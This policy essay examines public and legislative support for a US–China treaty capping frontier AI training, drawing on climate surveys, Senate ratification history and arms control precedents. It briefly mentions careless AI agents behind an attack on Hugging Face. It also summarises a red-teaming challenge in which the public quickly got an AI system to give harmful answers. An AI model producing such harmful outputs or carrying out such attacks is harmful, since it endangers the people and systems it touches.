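The World Bank polled people in 16 countries on whether their country should act if the Copenhagen climate talks succeeded, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they failed. Across the countries, 86% said yes to both, with 96% in China and 73% in the United States. The word "responsibility" may have encouraged people to say yes, but the other poll found almost as much support with more neutral wording.

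Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what their country should do if other countries used more or less fossil fuel. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase in American use) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing. It rose to 64 if they made small cuts and to more than 70 if they made large ones, but it did not fall if they burned more.

The sample came from an online work platform and had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so the averages probably overstate support for climate action in the country as a whole. But the pattern was much the same in both parties.

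In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. They concluded that broken promises abroad would probably not turn people against the agreement, even though respondents had strong preferences about how much other countries contributed.

Evidence on whether Americans and Chinese differ in conditional cooperation is limited. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) cites a 2019 experiment by Stroik and others that found some American adults who would cooperate only if others did, but almost none among Chinese respondents or students.

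Aklin and colleagues tested a common diplomatic offer, a promise to do more if others do more. They surveyed over 10,000 people in ten large emitters, including China and the United States. A conditional promise by a foreign country did not raise support for emissions cuts at home. An unconditional promise raised support slightly, and only if the promise went further than the respondent already wanted. An American president might offer to cap AI training if China did. Going by these results, the offer alone would win over few Chinese citizens, though an actual American cut in AI training might win over some.

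People did want their own country's promises to be conditional once the cuts became very deep, possibly because they feared taking on more than their share. This exception may matter a lot for AI, since stopping frontier development would be a deep cut.

People who oppose retaliating in kind can still support other punishments. Tingley and Tomz asked Americans how to respond to a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Only 2 or 3% wanted to burn more fuel in response, but 37% wanted to cut off trade, and this rose to 51% if the country had made its promise in a treaty. Support for public criticism rose from 48% to 59%. At most 3% supported military action. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre under MIRI's draft could not count on public backing, although AI might frighten people more than coal does.

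### Why other countries' efforts matter

People might prefer broad agreements because they work better or because they are fairer. The 2012 experiment provides evidence for both reasons. Increasing participation from 20 countries to 160 raised support by 20 points among people who strongly favoured international climate cooperation, but by only 9 among those who did not. That makes sense if people who want lower emissions care most about whether a treaty reduces emissions.

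Bechtel and Scheve also had respondents play a game before showing them any treaties. Each respondent decided how much of a gift card they would give to another winner if they won one, depending on how much the other winner gave. People who matched the other winner's generosity seem to have applied the same rule to states, because the number of countries in a treaty affected their support almost twice as much as it affected other respondents' support.

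Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tested the two motives more directly. In April 2019, they asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the UK about a carbon tax. Approval was 53% if only their own country adopted it and 59% if other major economies did too. Some respondents were also told how much climate damage experts expected the tax to prevent. Other countries' participation still raised support among those told it would prevent most of the damage. But it made almost no difference among those told it would prevent only a little, so fairness alone did not raise support when people expected the tax to be ineffective.

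A second experiment, which included Americans, set the costs to the respondent's country and to other major economies separately. A very high cost at home lowered support by 25 points if other countries paid very little, and by 21 points if they paid a great deal. Even high costs abroad therefore made people only slightly more willing to accept high costs at home.

People also preferred costs to be exactly equal across countries. They did not want other countries to pay more than their own, although self-interested voters should want this. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that voters may dislike inequality, or may expect sacrifices abroad to create pressure for more sacrifices at home.

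Apart from fairness, personal interest also affects support for climate cooperation. In *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017) matched people's jobs to data on pollution in each industry. They argue that the cost to people's own industries and their social norms both help explain their views. So a chip designer may oppose an AI treaty even if she considers its terms fair.

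This evidence suggests that voters care most about what a climate treaty will cost them, and next about whether enough countries are taking part for it to work. A sharing rule that seems fair increases support slightly. Some studies found reciprocity and others did not, but they conflict less than they seem to because they mostly tested different things. People are more willing to act when other countries make an effort, but they rarely want to give up when other countries fail to.

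### How AI differs from climate change

If a country that produces 10% of the world's emissions halves its own, world emissions fall by 5% even if no other country acts, so it is reasonable for voters to want their country to act alone. A pause in AI development by one country might achieve much less. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months. If the main danger is the first superintelligence, regardless of who builds it, the pause would change the builder and the date but might not prevent the disaster.

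Other AI dangers are more like emissions. Every laboratory that trains careless agents adds to the chance of another attack like the one on Hugging Face, so rules in one country would prevent some accidents. Voters who worry mainly about accidents therefore have good reason to support American rules whatever China does, while those mainly worried about superintelligence have good reason to insist that China stop too.

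Rivalry is the other important difference. A country that pauses AI development alone may give an adversary a military advantage, whereas a country that cuts its emissions alone may lose some factories but doesn't usually become easier to attack. American voters could therefore see a Chinese refusal to accept limits as both unfair and a threat.

Trade between the United States and China may be a better comparison here. In survey experiments about their trade war, 67% to 72% of Americans and 77% to 84% of Chinese respondents approved of answering the other country's tariff cut with one of their own, whether their government's cut was smaller, equal or larger. But when their own government had cut tariffs first and the other side responded with a smaller cut, approval fell sharply in both countries. Climate surveys show no such reaction to other countries' failures, but we should expect it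 with AI if people think of AI mainly as a contest.

Support for an AI treaty seems likely to be more conditional on what rivals do than support for a climate treaty, at least in the two leading countries, but nobody has measured by how much. The American polls in which respondents put safety before the race with China are evidence against this, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer that way. Kenya has no national lead to lose, so support there might depend less on what rivals did and more on what the treaty offered Kenya.

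China's signature might also add less support than its government would expect. In the carbon tax experiment, other countries' participation barely affected support if experts thought the policy would achieve little. Americans might likewise see little point in a joint cap if they believed that inspectors could not find hidden Chinese chips.

The dislike of exempting poor countries could also be stronger, because many Americans would probably see China, their main rival, as the country being let off. Easier terms for China might therefore reduce support by more than the 5 to 7 points that separated the climate rules. The effect of cost is harder to predict. Households pay a carbon tax in their energy bills, but no bill would show them the loss from a medicine that arrives two years late. Voters might underrate this loss until an opponent of the treaty pointed it out.

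### A survey that would test this for AI

Researchers have adapted these methods to other subjects. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, for example, describes two experiments on how the design of an international agreement affects Americans' support for global efforts to recover from COVID-19. A survey about AI could have two parts and use the same wording in the United States and China.

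The first part would give each person one of eight short descriptions of a pause in frontier AI development. The descriptions would vary three facts independently: whether the rival country also pauses, whether experts expect the danger to fall a lot or a little, and whether the respondent's country keeps its position in AI or loses ground. If people turned against the pause whenever the rival refused, even when told that the danger would fall a lot and their country would keep its position, they would be reacting to unfairness. If support fell only when their country lost ground, rivalry would be the better explanation. Some combinations would need a plausible story, such as a rival that refuses to pause but doesn't overtake because it lacks chips.

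In the second part, respondents would choose between pairs of treaties with these features:

| Feature | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Sharing rule | Same cap on training runs; equal percentage cut in computing power; same ceiling for each country; equal shares per person |
| Cut by the respondent's country | None; 20%; 40%; 60% |
| Cut by the rival | None; 20%; 40%; 60% |
| Cost to the household | Nothing; $10, $50 or $100 a month |
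| Delay to better medical AI | None; one year; five years |
| Inspectors | Own government; both governments; independent commission |
| Help for poorer states | None; money; access to models |

Some treaties would state the rule and others only the cuts, since a treaty that listed both could contradict itself. Comparing the two kinds would also show whether people react to a principle or to its results. With the computing power in the earlier example, a 40% cut for both countries takes 30 units from the United States and 6 from China, so it looks equal in percentages but not in units. Half the respondents could see the percentages and half the units. If Americans accepted the percentages but rejected the units, their idea of a fair share would depend largely on how politicians described it.

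The survey would have to be large, because the most interesting effects may be small. In the climate experiment, high costs abroad reduced the effect of very high costs at home by only 4 points. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 6,000 people in each country, with each person judging six pairs of treaties, to detect a difference of that size reliably.

Finally, the researchers could tell all respondents that the treaty was in force and that inspectors had found a secret training run in the rival country, then ask whether they wanted to leave the treaty, stop selling chips to the violator, demand more inspections, or do nothing. In the climate surveys, almost nobody wanted their own country to pollute more because another country had. If large numbers of Americans and Chinese wanted their countries to resume training runs, voters would see AI as a different kind of problem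 from climate change, and one violation could end public support for the treaty in both countries.

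## What legislatures have demanded before ratifying

Even if most voters supported an AI treaty, their government might not be able to ratify it. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present approve it, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present. Those 34 could all come from the 17 least populous states, which by a rough calculation contain about 7% of Americans.

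### Who must approve a treaty

A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement instead. Some executive agreements need a law passed by a simple majority in each house of Congress, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union this way. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, so Congress, in approving it, urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

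A president can also make an agreement alone if the Constitution or an existing law gives him the power. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes their statement as brief and non-binding.

An American president would find it difficult to adopt a compute cap alone. A 1961 arms control law prevents presidents from agreeing on their own to significant limits on the country's weapons, and lawyers could argue for years over whether a general-purpose AI model is a weapon. Congress would probably also have to pass a law before the government could punish a company for exceeding the cap. A president acting alone could more easily agree to share test results or report incidents.

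In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. It rarely opposes the Communist Party's leaders, so a treaty's supporters would need to persuade those leaders, the ministries and the armed forces first. According to Lawfare, actors outside the state have much less influence on AI policy in China than in the United States. Ratification isn't automatic in China either, since it signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it.

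The British government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can block ratification by voting against the treaty, as many times as the government tries. The House of Lords can only make the government explain itself. A government with a Commons majority can usually expect to win. Treaties do not change British law by themselves, so Parliament would also have to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter private data centres.

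### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the U.S. Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which set out what it would want from an agreement. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution needed only a simple majority and did not bind the president.

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed signing any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also set specific commitments for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed signing one that would seriously harm the American economy, and asked for a detailed analysis of the costs.

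Robert Byrd, the Democrat who wrote the resolution with the Republican Chuck Hagel, thought fair targets should depend on a country's level of development, according to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). He thought the first commitments could be modest but rejected letting developing countries start later. He also dismissed the responsibility standard, saying "the time for pointing fingers is over".

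Byrd's complaint about fairness was closely tied to his fear that the treaty wouldn't work. If factories moved from Ohio to Mexico, Americans would lose jobs and the world would emit just as much. Wendell Ford, a Democrat from the coal state of Kentucky, said the treaty looked like "a massive foreign aid package paid for with American jobs."

Hagel also doubted the science, asked whether an international agency would inspect American companies or even shut them down, and worried about limits on fuel for the armed forces. But Byrd thought the evidence of warming was strong enough to act on. Both could vote for the same text because it didn't address the science, so the unanimous vote doesn't show that 95 senators cared mainly about fairness.

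Senators had no reliable estimate of the treaty's economic cost. Ford said it could eliminate 600,000 jobs a year, Hagel cited a union estimate of up to 1.5 million, and a newspaper article that Hagel put into the record gave a figure of 250,000. The Clinton administration had just abandoned its own economic model, so it had no figure to offer in response.

Byrd told the Senate in *Global Climate Change* (1998) that senators from a monitoring group chaired by Hagel had joined the American delegation at Kyoto. The protocol still set no emissions limits for developing countries, and President Clinton never submitted it for approval. Biniaz notes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution was not limited to Kyoto.

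### The nuclear test ban and New START

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would forbid all nuclear test explosions. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 48 votes to 51, when ratification needed 67. The treaty applied the same rule to every country, but in one respect the rule favoured the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45. A compute cap that let companies keep their existing models would protect an American lead in a similar way, but the test ban's advantage did not persuade enough senators.

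Opponents mainly objected that inspectors might miss very small explosions, and that without testing the United States could not be sure its ageing warheads would work. The first objection was partly about burdens, because a ban restricts only the countries that obey it. Weapons laboratories were developing computer simulations to replace tests, but many senators doubted that the simulations would be good enough.

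Party politics mattered too. Four Republicans voted for the test ban and no Democrat voted against it. Sixty-two senators had asked to postpone the vote, which came after a short debate. Byrd voted "present" to protest the rushed procedure.

In December 2010 the US Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia already had fewer than 700, so the second limit required cuts only from the United States. The treaty also left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more than the United States, so the Senate required the president to seek talks with Russia about that disparity within a year of the treaty taking effect.

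Obama also promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years modernising the nuclear weapons complex. The plans included a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Both of Tennessee's Republican senators voted for the treaty, though this doesn't prove that the plant won their votes. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty.

| | Byrd–Hagel, 1997 | Test ban, 1999 | New START, 2010 |
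|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 95–0 for the resolution | 48–51 | 71–26 |
| Unequal burdens | No new limits for developing countries | Rivals might test secretly | Launcher cuts only for the US; no limit on short-range weapons |
| Verification | Foreign inspectors in American companies | Small explosions hard to detect | Fewer inspections than under the previous treaty |
| Cost | Jobs and energy prices | Less certainty about ageing warheads | Possible limits on missile defence; money for modernisation |
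| Party | No votes against from either party | 4 Republicans for; no Democrats against | 13 Republicans for; no Democrats against |

In these cases, senators cared about unequal burdens but did not always consider them decisive. In 2010 they accepted unequal cuts in return for money and a promise of further talks. In 1999 they rejected a formally equal ban because they doubted that others would obey it. Three cases can't establish a general rule, especially since the first was not a vote on a finished treaty. But an American president would probably gain more votes for an AI treaty by making cheating easy to detect than by refining the formula for sharing burdens.

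### The advantage of a hawkish leader

The president's reputation may also affect how much a treaty's opponents can demand. Drawing on survey experiments, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that hawks find it easier to win support for arms control, because a leader known for distrusting the other side is more believable when he calls a deal safe. A dove may need endorsements from hawks, who can ask for something in return, such as higher military spending. The money Obama promised in 2010 fits this pattern.

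Trump, who wants to keep the American lead over China, is a hawk on AI. If he changed his mind and signed a treaty, Republican senators would find it hard to call him naive about China. A Democratic president who had campaigned for a pause would presumably have to offer those senators more. But the president best placed to get a treaty ratified may also be the least interested in negotiating it.

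### The Sanders–Casar bill

Some members of Congress want limits now. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar introduced their bills in the Senate and the House in late September 2026.

The House bill would pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year. People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

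The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but its scope is unclear. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A critic could argue that some existing models already meet the looser definition. Treaty negotiators would need a more precise one, since American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree on whether a system is banned.

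*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says the United States would also pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. But American companies would have to stop first. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Their objection resembles the Senate's in 1997.

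Some laboratory heads have made similar conditional offers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, though he has since called a full pause undesirable.

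Passing the bill first could make a treaty easier or harder to negotiate. If American companies had already stopped, a treaty would require little more of them and would add Chinese restraint. But China would already have the American pause without giving anything in exchange, and American negotiators could offer only to keep it in place.

Common Dreams reports that in a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposed domestic pause and ban and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. That is a good result for a bill from two progressives, but respondents might react differently to a treaty that gave China easier terms.

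In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats won both chambers in November, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress also can't negotiate a treaty without the president.

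### What each side could ask for

Judging by past votes and current bills, American senators could ask for:

- **Chinese limits that start on the same day as American ones.** By Byrd's standard, China could have lighter limits at first, but not a later start.
- **An official estimate of the costs**, by industry and by state.
- **Evidence that inspectors could catch a hidden training run.** In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported.
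- **Continued chip controls.** In a bill that the U.S. Senate (2026) received in April, three Republicans and three Democrats proposed requiring licences to export certain chips.
- **Exemptions for the nuclear weapons laboratories.** Their simulations run on supercomputers, some of which contain the kind of chips that companies use to train AI.
- **A new vote whenever the parties lower the cap.**

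The last request would let 34 senators block the treaty's upkeep every year. The Senate might instead approve a schedule for lowering the cap in advance, and then need to vote only on departures from it. If the cap started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year, roughly matching recent improvements in training methods, it would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after three years.

Chinese leaders would probably ask the United States to relax its chip restrictions, since their ministries have objected to them. They could also ask for equally frequent inspections in both countries, protection for military secrets, and freedom to use AI throughout the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a tension between the work of a new Chinese AI safety association and the government's focus on development. A compromise could allow chip sales only to Chinese data centres that had registered and accepted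 inspectors. Senators might accept that more readily than a general relaxation, although China would still depend on American suppliers.

Both governments would also need officials who could carry out the deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Before approving a treaty, senators could therefore reasonably ask who would run the inspections.

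Some domestic groups might demand side payments too.

| Who loses | What they lose | Possible side payment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories in California, Beijing and Hangzhou | Stronger models to sell | Contracts for safety research |
| Data-centre owners in Virginia, Texas and Guizhou | Customers for large training runs | Government purchases of computing time for medicine or weather forecasting |
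| Chipmakers in California, Arizona and Shanghai | Growth in sales | Orders for chips with built-in monitoring |
| Armed forces | More capable military AI | Money for cyber defence |

Obama's promise to win ratification of New START came to about $8.5 billion a year. The same sum would be too small to compensate the whole AI industry, since it is little more than 1% of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. A president seeking 67 votes would do better to concentrate the money in states whose senators were undecided. Chinese leaders don't need to win votes this way, but provincial officials who have promoted local data centres could still resist or quietly evade a cap.

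Some side payments could also undermine the treaty. If a president won senators' support with a large military AI programme, China would have reason to doubt that the United States wanted to slow the race.

### Conditions for raising the cap

A legislature might accept a heavy burden more readily if it knew when the burden would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a treaty with a compute cap should address this, and distinguishes conditions for raising the cap in steps from conditions for ending the treaty. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined but some states with weaker AI programmes have not.

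None of the nuclear, naval, biological weapons and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed contains specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave. He judges possible conditions mainly by how accurately they track the danger, and then by how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily parties could verify them, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

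| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy, in Finke's judgement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Developers could prepare for the expiry |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Someone could stage incidents to keep the cap |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | An indispensable country could refuse to join |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Experts disagree about what would be enough |

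The last condition is the most closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which people tried to make an AI system produce harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days, so a cap that depended on the first result would have risen too soon.

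Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty during which a new organisation works out the conditions and proposes them to the parties. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Waiting would give researchers time to learn more, but it would also help any state that expected to win an open race. That state could reject every proposal and then demand concessions for agreeing to an extension.

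### How a right to leave changes the bargain

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. In his example, a non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. If a party gave notice when construction began, the treaty would stop binding it by about the time the new data centre opened. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, so the non-party could train models for eight months before the party was free to respond.

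This reasoning only suits a high cap. Finke assumes that a training run at the cap would need about as much computing power as one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. A run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 1,000 H200 chips for a month, and an outsider could put those in an existing building. Parties that wanted such a low cap would have to rely more on controlling chip sales than on withdrawing quickly. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

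Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements. New START required three months, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty before it required six, and the 1922 naval treaty required two years.

A right to leave can make a treaty more attractive because it limits what a country loses if the treaty turns out badly. Suppose a senator thinks the United States has a 70% chance of gaining 4 from a treaty and a 30% chance of losing 10. On these invented figures, the treaty is worth −0.2 on average, so she should vote against it. If the country could leave early and lose only 2 in the bad case, the average would rise to 2.2.

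However, China would also have the right to withdraw. If it did so when the treaty would otherwise have succeeded, and the United States lost 5 as a result, the treaty would no longer be worth joining once the chance of such a withdrawal exceeded about 35%. With a short notice period, a country that had prepared in secret would also have a head start over one that had not.

MIRI's rule would require a state to give up its large chip clusters before leaving the treaty. This would make the other parties safer, but senators would hardly see it as protection, because the United States would have to give up its own clusters before it could respond to a new threat.

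In the United States, it is also easier to leave a treaty than to join one. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking senators to vote. China could therefore see an American ratification as binding only until a later president objects. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty. But nobody has tested the NATO law in court, and senators who want the treaty to be easy to leave might refuse to vote for it if it came with such a law.

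## Whether uneven burdens weaken legitimacy and compliance

A government that thinks its share of a treaty's burdens is unfair may withdraw, cheat or obstruct inspectors years after its legislature approved the treaty. But governments also abandon treaties for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as a change of ruler or a recession, so it is hard to tell how much unfairness adds to the risk.

### Why a state might obey a treaty it dislikes

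In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the international lawyer Thomas Franck tried to explain why governments obey many rules that nobody enforces. He argued that a rule pulls states towards compliance if they believe its makers followed a proper process. The pull is stronger if the text is clear, carries the recognised marks of authority, is applied consistently, and fits the accepted procedures for making international law. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very clear, but under MIRI's draft it would apply inconsistently, because owners of existing models above the cap could keep selling access to them.

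Franck's *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995) treats fairness as a combination of proper process and just distribution. On that view, diplomats could follow every procedure and still write a treaty that is unfair because it gives some states too little.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, object that Franck's 1990 book did not distinguish clearly enough between a rule's right to be obeyed and people's belief in that right. They focus mainly on the right itself and set a lower standard for it than full justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if everyone supported only institutions they considered perfectly just, no institution would have enough support to function. An unfair division of burdens therefore counts against a treaty but doesn't automatically cancel its right to be obeyed.

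They propose three tests for an international institution:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. MIRI's provision for military strikes on non-parties would be the hardest part of its draft to defend here.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that states can't get without it, and no feasible alternative should provide much more.
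- **Integrity.** Its conduct must match its own rules and goals. In the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. An AI treaty council that punished Brazil but excused the United States would fail in the same way.

An institution can fail a test of legitimacy and still be legitimate if it is willing to improve and the alternative is bad enough, such as a likely catastrophe.

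Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that a state's consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. Weak states can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, because staying out would hurt them too much, and the same would be true of an AI treaty that cut off chips to non-members. But demanding every state's consent would give dictatorships a veto. Buchanan and Keohane instead presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. On this account, China's signature would add nothing to an AI treaty's legitimacy, even though the treaty could hardly work without it.

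Finally, they demand that outsiders be able to find out what an institution does and challenge it. They note that the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. A council of two governments would have the same defect. An AI treaty's inspectors would have to keep commercial and military secrets, but they could still publish how many sites they had visited in each country and how many violations they had found.

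This matters for compliance because, as Buchanan and Keohane argue, support based on moral reasons may last longer than support based on self-interest or fear, since a state's interests can change and a threat may stop being credible. They present this as a possibility and do not test it against how states have behaved.

### Compliance with treaties that ask little

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually try to keep their treaties. In their account, governments negotiate terms that suit them, and officials then follow the rules out of habit because reconsidering every decision would take a lot of time and effort. They thought violations usually result from ambiguous text, a lack of money or skilled officials, or too little time to make the required changes. They therefore recommended clearer rules, more information and practical help,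 and considered sanctions mostly a waste of effort.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks high because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway. If an AI treaty capped training at 10³⁰ FLOP, every state would comply but the treaty would achieve nothing, since reaching the cap in a month would take about a billion H200 chips. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement, which agrees with Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements.

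It is hard to study how unfairness affects compliance, because an uneven treaty requires large changes from some parties and small ones from others. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the United States would have both a complaint and a strong temptation to cheat, while Uruguay would have neither. If the United States then cheated and Uruguay didn't, nobody could tell whether resentment or temptation was responsible.

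The two theories have different implications for AI. A poor country might fail to register its chip clusters because it had no trained inspectors, and help would solve that problem. The United States and China have plenty of capable officials, so a secret training run in either country would almost certainly be deliberate.

### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty ended a race to build battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the first three countries.

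Japan's delegates had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, because their naval planners believed a fleet of that size could defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60%. Japan was already spending nearly a third of its government budget on the navy and could not outbuild a much richer country. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer in its own waters.

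Many Japanese officers still considered the ratio dangerous and insulting. A second treaty in 1930 also limited smaller warships, and allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in these classes overall. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted it over the objections of the naval general staff, and a nationalist shot him that November. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit as the other two powers. They refused, and Japan gave notice in December that it would leave at the end of 1936. It had stayed within its battleship tonnage limit until then, though several of its heavy cruisers exceeded the weight limit.

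Resentment of the ratio clearly helped the treaty's opponents in Japan, but the ratio alone can't explain why Japan accepted the treaty in 1922 and rejected it in 1934. Between those years, the army had seized Manchuria, Japan had announced it was leaving the League of Nations, and the navy had forced out many of the treaty's supporters. A government planning to expand in China had reason to want a larger fleet, however fair the ratio was. France and Italy were allowed little more than half of Japan's tonnage, and neither gave notice to end the treaty, although both refused to accept the full set of new limits in 1930.

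Another explanation, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), is that inspection must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. They find that this problem undermined arms control between the world wars and in other periods. It helps explain why the naval powers limited battleships, which are hard to hide, more readily than other weapons. It explains Japan's departure less well, since Japan objected openly to the size of its share. After leaving, Japan built the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history, and kept its true size secret.

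### Two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, it receives a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties will negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

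India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory. It also refused to sign the 1996 nuclear test ban because, according to the Processes of International Negotiation Network's *PIN•Points* (2013), it thought nuclear negotiations should aim to eliminate the weapons instead of making the division between "haves" and "have-nots" permanent.

India also had a military reason to refuse the treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. Pakistan stayed out largely because India did, and Israel believed it faced a threat to its existence. The states that refused the treaty were more alike in having dangerous neighbours than in their ideas of fairness.

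Most states without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have kept their promise not to acquire them, but many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their own promise to pursue disarmament. Mikhail Troitskiy wrote in *PIN•Points* that by 2013 the United States and Russia had cut their deployed warheads by up to 90% from the Cold War peak but still held well over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy* (2013) describes some cuts made without a treaty. In the early 1990s the American and Soviet presidents announced coordinated reductions in short-range weapons, and Britain and France followed with cuts of their own.

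Troitskiy thinks that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm encourages other states to acquire nuclear weapons. He points out that several nuclear programmes advanced between the late 1990s and 2010, when American and Russian arms talks had stalled. This is weak evidence, because Pakistan and North Korea had started their programmes much earlier. He is more convincing when he says that the nuclear powers give other states a moral argument for acquiring the weapons by calling them indispensable to their own security, though a government that has this argument may still not want the weapons.

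The political scientist Nina Tannenwald distinguishes justice, which concerns how benefits and burdens are divided, from fairness, which means treating like cases alike. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states raises a question of justice. A complaint about fairness arose in 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India for civilian use. India had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, yet it gained much of what South Africa had obtained by dismantling its weapons and joining.

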